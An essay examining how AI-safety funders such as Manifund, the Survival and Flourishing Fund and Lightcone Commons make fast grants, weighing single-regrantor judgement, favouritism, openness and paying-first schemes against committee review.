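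In January 2024, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gave $190,000 to a team led by two students. The team paid consultants to write about 3,600 questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The resulting benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is now the standard way to test whether researchers have removed dangerous knowledge from a model. Manifund does not say whether the team could have raised the money elsewhere.

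The most modest success is the 2024 edition of Leech's survey of AI safety research. Chen had appealed to small donors to fund it, and Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000, enough for a basic version. Open Philanthropy then added $5,000 after one of its staff read Chen's appeal, and other donors gave $12,000. The survey came out in December 2024 but drew about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous one, and Leech never produced the polished version planned for policymakers. Richardson would still have approved the grant knowing all this, but Nanda was less enthusiastic.

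### Grants that Richardson thought a poor fit

Richardson's review also listed three regrants that seemed less suitable. They totaled $550,000, about 18% of what regrantors gave outside the 2025 cycle.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, for a trial version of a new benchmark. The proposal was confidential, so other funders could learn little from it. Epoch already had money from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and Richardson wondered whether those funders had considered this project less valuable than Epoch's other work. Richardson also worried that a good benchmark would help companies train more capable models, which might increase the risk of catastrophe.

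Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, an online magazine published by CAIS. Richardson liked the magazine but thought that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's own organisation could give to it directly. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old, and argued that the weapons benchmark was a similar grant that had been around long enough to judge.

Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organisation that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Richardson feared that it was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders and that more money wouldn't solve this. Gleave defended the grant, pointing out that SaferAI was one of very few groups influencing AI policy in the European Union and couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

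Richardson was judging whether the three grants suited regranting, and described the whole review as "low-confidence, hot takes", so this doesn't show that the grants failed. In the same post, Chen said that some of these organisations deserved much more funding. Chen also noticed that each grant was for $100,000 or more, went to an established organisation with plenty of money, and came from a single, very busy regrantor.

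Manifund published the review just as the 2025 cycle began, and the pattern of grants changed only a little. The average grant fell from about $17,000 to $14,000. Some regrantors still made large grants to well-known organisations, but several now backed the same one, as they did with Forethought. Richardson would count that as an improvement, because it means more than one expert thought the project worth funding.

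### The projects without a follow-up

Manifund picked the successes in its 2026 appeal after seeing how they turned out. A staff member asked Claude, an AI system, to rank past regrants, and the appeal included Claude's first five choices and its eighth. These cover seven grantees out of 201 projects. A fund that expects most of its grants to fail can reasonably point to its best ones, but almost any fund that has backed 201 projects could list seven good ones. Without knowing how the rest did, a donor can't tell whether the regrantors chose well or just made a lot of grants.

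There is also no comparison group, and the talented people regrantors look for often succeed without a particular grant. Manifund could learn more by following up on the 150 proposals from its 2023 open call and comparing those regrantors funded with those they almost funded. If the rejected applicants found other money within a few months and did equally well, the regrants would have achieved little beyond letting the funded projects start earlier.

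Reports of disappointing results are rare, but Timaeus wrote one about its second Manifund project. In 2024 it asked for $670,000 to apply its methods to practical safety problems and received $80,680. Timaeus reported in August 2026 that it had not tried to complete all four studies it had proposed. It never built its planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, though other researchers succeeded with a similar idea. It dropped a study of how long prompts can defeat a model's safety training. A third study led to a paper funded by the AI Security Institute, and a fourth produced a position paper and ongoing research. Hoogland blamed limited funding and changing priorities, and apologised for reporting more than a year after the work that Manifund's donors paid for had ended.

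## What is lost with less checking, and can it be recovered without delay?

Only the regrantor has to judge the research and the applicant for a Manifund regrant, so there may be no second person to notice what the regrantor has missed, as there would be on a committee.

### One person's judgement

Joel Becker's first year as a regrantor shows how hard it can be to know where your own judgement is good. Becker had no deep expertise in any one field and had counted on a large professional network, but it led to only two grants. Becker guessed that an unusually isolated year may have meant fewer leads from talking to people in person, and that contacts may save their most ambitious ideas for someone with more than $50,000 to give. The one recommendation that led to a grant came from somebody who had already funded the same person.

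Becker was wrong about where grants would come from, but that doesn't mean the choices were bad, and Becker still stands by most of them. Becker's early self-doubt eased because other regrantors agreed with the reasoning or deferred to it, and because other funders later backed most of the projects. But a regrantor who defers to Becker adds money without a second opinion, and a later funder may have been influenced by Becker's grant.

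In Becker's experience, deciding alone also led to more careful decisions. Becker thought harder about regrants than about personal donations, mostly because Becker felt responsible for the outcome and didn't want to look foolish in front of colleagues. Becker also left some promising projects to people better able to judge them, and those projects all found funding. Regrantors can also ask for advice. When Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, the explanation Manifund published described Becker's view as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". But asking for advice is optional, and overconfident regrantors are probably the least likely to do it.

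Becker also worried about growth. A regrantor hears about only so many projects, so the first few grants may look unusually strong and later ones may get worse quickly. If so, a good early record is a poor reason to give a regrantor a much larger budget, which is how Manifund hopes to expand.

### Favouritism

Regrantors often know applicants as former students, colleagues or friends. Evan Hubinger, for instance, had mentored the founder of Timaeus, and any mentor has reasons to be generous to a former student. A rule against funding people you know would remove the bias, but also the private knowledge that regranting is meant to use.

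The fiercest dispute in 2023 was over the $50,000 budget for Rachel Weinberg, Chen's wife and Manifund's engineer. An anonymous commenter objected that Weinberg was young, hadn't finished college and had no record as a grantmaker. The commenter asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word, but admitted to having no evidence of bad intent. Chen praised Weinberg's engineering and had consulted a board of advisers before hiring her, but neither point was about her ability to choose grants. Chen was inclined to dismiss complaints about appearances and invited people to judge Weinberg's grants and code instead.

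Weinberg conceded more, agreeing that nobody else would hire her as a grantmaker. She had at first told Chen that she didn't want the budget. But she said that using the site as a regrantor had already led her to change the questions on the write-up form and the way the site showed projects that needed more money. She added that the $50,000 would otherwise have sat in a bank account, and that her grants were a better use of it.

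Weinberg's first argument is a good reason for her to make some grants, but not necessarily $50,000 worth. Two commenters thought $5,000 or $10,000 might have been enough. Chen answered that $10,000 pays for only a month or two of someone's salary, which is about one grant. The argument about the bank account is weaker, because Manifund reported the same year that it had a waiting list of qualified regrantors, and one of them could have had the money.

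### One willing funder is enough

A funder that turns a project down may have overlooked its value or found a real problem, and a regrantor who doesn't know the reason has to guess which. Becker believed that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on two projects that Becker funded for $8,000 and $10,000. Becker saw such projects as gaps to fill, and some probably were.

A wrong guess costs a few thousand dollars if the project simply fails, but the damage can be far greater if the project does harm, for example by spreading dangerous information. Suppose a harmful project would look good to 5% of funders, and each decides independently. A single funder would have a 5% chance of funding it. If all 13 regrantors in the 2025 cycle had considered it, the chance that at least one would fund it would have been 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Philosophers call this increase in risk the unilateralist's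 curse. The real risk may be lower, because regrantors can read each other's comments and decide against a grant. Manifund can also veto a grant, but its small staff would have to recognise a danger that a specialist had missed.

SFF takes five months to make grants, but it still struggled when it tried to get more opinions on potentially harmful ones in 2026. According to Manifund, it invited nine outside organisations to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The panel couldn't block a grant, though SFF's organisers had to correct earlier messages that suggested it could. Their chief executive also admitted that the round had caused confusion and that some grants recommended by evaluators hadn't gone ahead.

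### Three proposals from 2023

Regrantors who work separately can repeat each other's background checks, or skip them because each assumes someone else has done them. Either might have happened when five regrantors backed Forethought in the 2025 cycle. The checks matter more for applicants nobody knows well, because people seeking money have reason to "pitch themselves aggressively", as Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform, puts it.

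A commenter on Manifund's launch post, who had worked with the LTFF and seen the Future Fund's regranting, suggested three changes:

- Regrantors could vote on grants and average their scores, as the LTFF did.
- A regrantor could lead a small team instead of working alone.
- One full-time investigator could gather information on applicants for all the regrantors, keep a list of experts to consult, and follow up on past grants.

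Chen liked the first two ideas for large grants. Chen was open to hiring an investigator if the right person could be found, but wondered what the regrantor would then do besides scout for projects. Even if an investigator found out whether an applicant finished their last project, the regrantor would still have to decide whether the next one is worth $20,000.

Manifund doesn't appear to have adopted any of the three for regranting. In November 2026 it still described its regrantors as making "independent calls". The closest thing is grantmaking.ai, a separate initiative that Manifund houses. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications and screened out 143. In the end, 33 projects shared $1 million.

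The investigator is the most promising of the three, because they could check the applicant while the regrantor was still reading the proposal. The 2025 cycle had 146 grants in about 15 months, so one full-time investigator would have had roughly two working days for each. Checking applicants whom regrantors eventually turned down would have reduced that time, but regrantors could reuse checks already done for others.

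### Publishing everything

Manifund relies on openness for some of the checking a committee would do. In 2023, Chen said that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private, except perhaps dangerous information such as how to build a bomb. Chen also put the chance that Manifund would change course within a year at about 30%. Three years later, Manifund still publishes its grants and the reasons for them.

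Publishing grant information lets others catch problems. A reader may know the applicant, or another regrantor may see a flaw in the research plan. Becker, for example, left critical comments on several proposals. The objection to Weinberg's budget was possible only because Manifund had published the list of regrantors.

A public comment can stop a grant only if it arrives before the money does, which may leave less than a week on an urgent grant. Proposals from the open call can sit on the site for months, so the public has time to respond. But regrantors generally prefer to approach people privately, and the public may then not hear of a project until the regrantor has decided. Criticism after payment can affect whether the project gets more money or the regrantor gets another budget, but it can't undo the grant.

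Some of the most useful information is also unlikely to appear in a public comment. A former employer might tell a committee in confidence that an applicant is unreliable, but few people would post that under their own name. Weinberg's critic stayed anonymous, and another commenter still thought the discussion of Weinberg was hurtful.

Openness also reduces applicants' privacy. One early request on the site concerned medical expenses, and the commenter who proposed the investigator thought that only donors should be able to see such details. Another commenter noted that people with rare names lose more privacy, because a search engine can connect them with an old grant application more easily than it can a John Smith.

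Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* describes a compromise in which funders, evaluators and people with their own grant budgets can see an application by default, but applicants can hold back sensitive details until an evaluator asks for them. Many of the people most likely to spot a problem would still see the proposal, though those with access may show it to outside references.

Donors also need to trust that Manifund is open about itself. In September 2026, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) revealed that "Carol", who had been writing for Manifund's newsletter and helping its users for two months, was Caroline Ellison, who had gone to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. Chen apologised for the "minor deception" but defended the use of a pseudonym, and pointed to an accounting tool Ellison had built that found several wrongly recorded transactions. One commenter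 called the hire "truly terrible judgment", and another asked whether Manifund had considered anyone else. Donors can check some of Manifund's work because its accounts and code are public, but before the announcement they couldn't have known that Ellison was doing some of it.

### Paying first and reviewing later

SFF's Speculation Grants keep the committee but give some projects money before it meets. The programme began in 2022 with about 20 grantmakers and $4 million. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warned that individuals had chosen the grants "instead of a committee that reflects the values of the fund". Early grants included $20,000 for a cave exploration society. By early 2025, the programme had about 40 grantmakers, called Speculators, with a combined budget of about $20 million (SFF, 2025).

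An applicant fills in one form, which counts as both a request for a quick grant and an application to the next main round. Any Speculator can approve a grant alone, in principle within a week, though SFF promises no deadline. The main round's evaluators later assess the same project.

SFF explains the rest with an invented Speculator, Alice, who has a $200,000 budget and approves $50,000 for the "Beta Institute", leaving her with $150,000. If the main round's recommendation for the institute is later $200,000, it receives another $150,000. If the recommendation is $30,000 or nothing, the institute keeps the $50,000 but gets no more.

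To help decide how much of Alice's budget to restore, the evaluators also compare the value of her $50,000 with the best use of money in the round. In SFF's example, they value it at $33,000 by that standard. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the programme, then chooses what multiple of the assessed value to put back. If he triples it, Alice receives $99,000 and ends up with $249,000, compared with $183,000 if he puts back only the assessed value. When Alice is also an evaluator, SFF ignores her own scores in this calculation.

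Lightspeed Grants used a similar system, described in *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. It offered faster "venture grants" to applicants who couldn't wait 60 days for an answer. After a later evaluation, it raised or cut the budgets of the people who had approved those grants.

The later review is a check on a Speculator's judgement, but it comes months after the grant, usually before anyone can tell whether the project has worked. So Alice's budget depends on whether the evaluators agree with her, which gives her a reason to fund what she thinks they will like. SFF allows her to back projects the evaluators won't value, but her budget will shrink if she does. This could bring back the pressure to make safe choices that regranting is supposed to remove.

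The system is also better at correcting a mistaken grant than a mistaken rejection. A Speculation Grant guarantees a project a place in the main round, and SFF says that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. Evaluators can admit other projects, but a project that no Speculator funds will usually not get a full review.

### Repaying the first funder

Lightcone Commons, which the team behind the LessWrong forum launched in July 2026, runs funding rounds for several donors at once. Donors can also give budgets to "direct grantors", who pay for projects immediately (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to that project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. Other donors who like the project therefore share the cost of funding it early, which should reduce funder chicken.

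Each donor can review a direct grant personally before payment, ask Lightcone's staff to go through a checklist, or let the money go out at once. But no donor or evaluator can block another's grant, so the platform doesn't stop a harmful project that has one determined supporter.

None of these systems requires the recipient to return the money if the later review goes badly. They differ mainly in what happens to the person who chose the grant.

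| Quick grant | Effect on the person who chose it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrant | None automatically, as there is no scheduled review, though Manifund may offer a smaller budget next time | The regrantor's donor |
| SFF Speculation Grant | SFF restores little or none of the money to their budget | Jaan Tallinn |
| Lightcone direct grant | The round doesn't refill their budget, though a donor may repay part of it for a near miss | The donor who supplied the budget |

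The risk of losing some of their grant budget may make Speculators more careful, but it does little to deter them from funding dangerous projects. SFF describes no extra penalty for a grant that does harm, so a Speculator may lose no more budget after a disaster than after a project that achieves nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's results give a rough idea of how much money goes out that its evaluators wouldn't have approved. In the second half of 2023, the fund reported that $2.51 million of the $21.29 million linked to its round had already been paid beyond what the evaluators recommended. That is about 12%, but it includes a grant Tallinn made to MIT on his own, so the share from Speculation Grants was smaller. The evaluators may also have undervalued some of those grants.

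How much such losses matter depends on how easily donors can replace the money. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted said that Claude put the chance at 10%, but that they would have guessed higher themselves. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both fund SFF's main round, have much of their wealth tied to AI. After a crash, a good project might need the money that a careless grant used up in 2026. Tallinn could also put less into refilling Speculators' budgets, including those of people who had chosen well.

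Lightcone Commons may make quick grants less necessary by speeding up review. It aims to hold a round every month, and Habryka hopes this will cut the average wait to two or three weeks. If a project's value is proportional to the time left before 2030, a three-week wait now reduces it by about 2%. A panel would then be worth the wait even if it were only slightly better than one person at choosing projects. But Habryka expected evaluators to spend at least 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round, and they may not manage that every month. Lightcone also limited direct grants in its first round, so there is little evidence yet of how well either part works.

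### What a long review missed

On 30 September 2026, after a review of more than five months, SFF announced its recommendations for the year's main round. Three days later it withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth. According to Manifund, SFF said it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Either SFF's reviewers missed the statements, or they could not have found them because Wentworth made them after the announcement.

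SFF could still cancel the part of the grant it hadn't paid, but an earlier Speculation Grant had already gone out. Regrantors could get similar protection on large grants by paying enough at once for the project to start and the rest after a fuller check. This would do less for the average grant of $14,000 in Manifund's 2025 cycle, because the first few months of work could easily use up most of the money.
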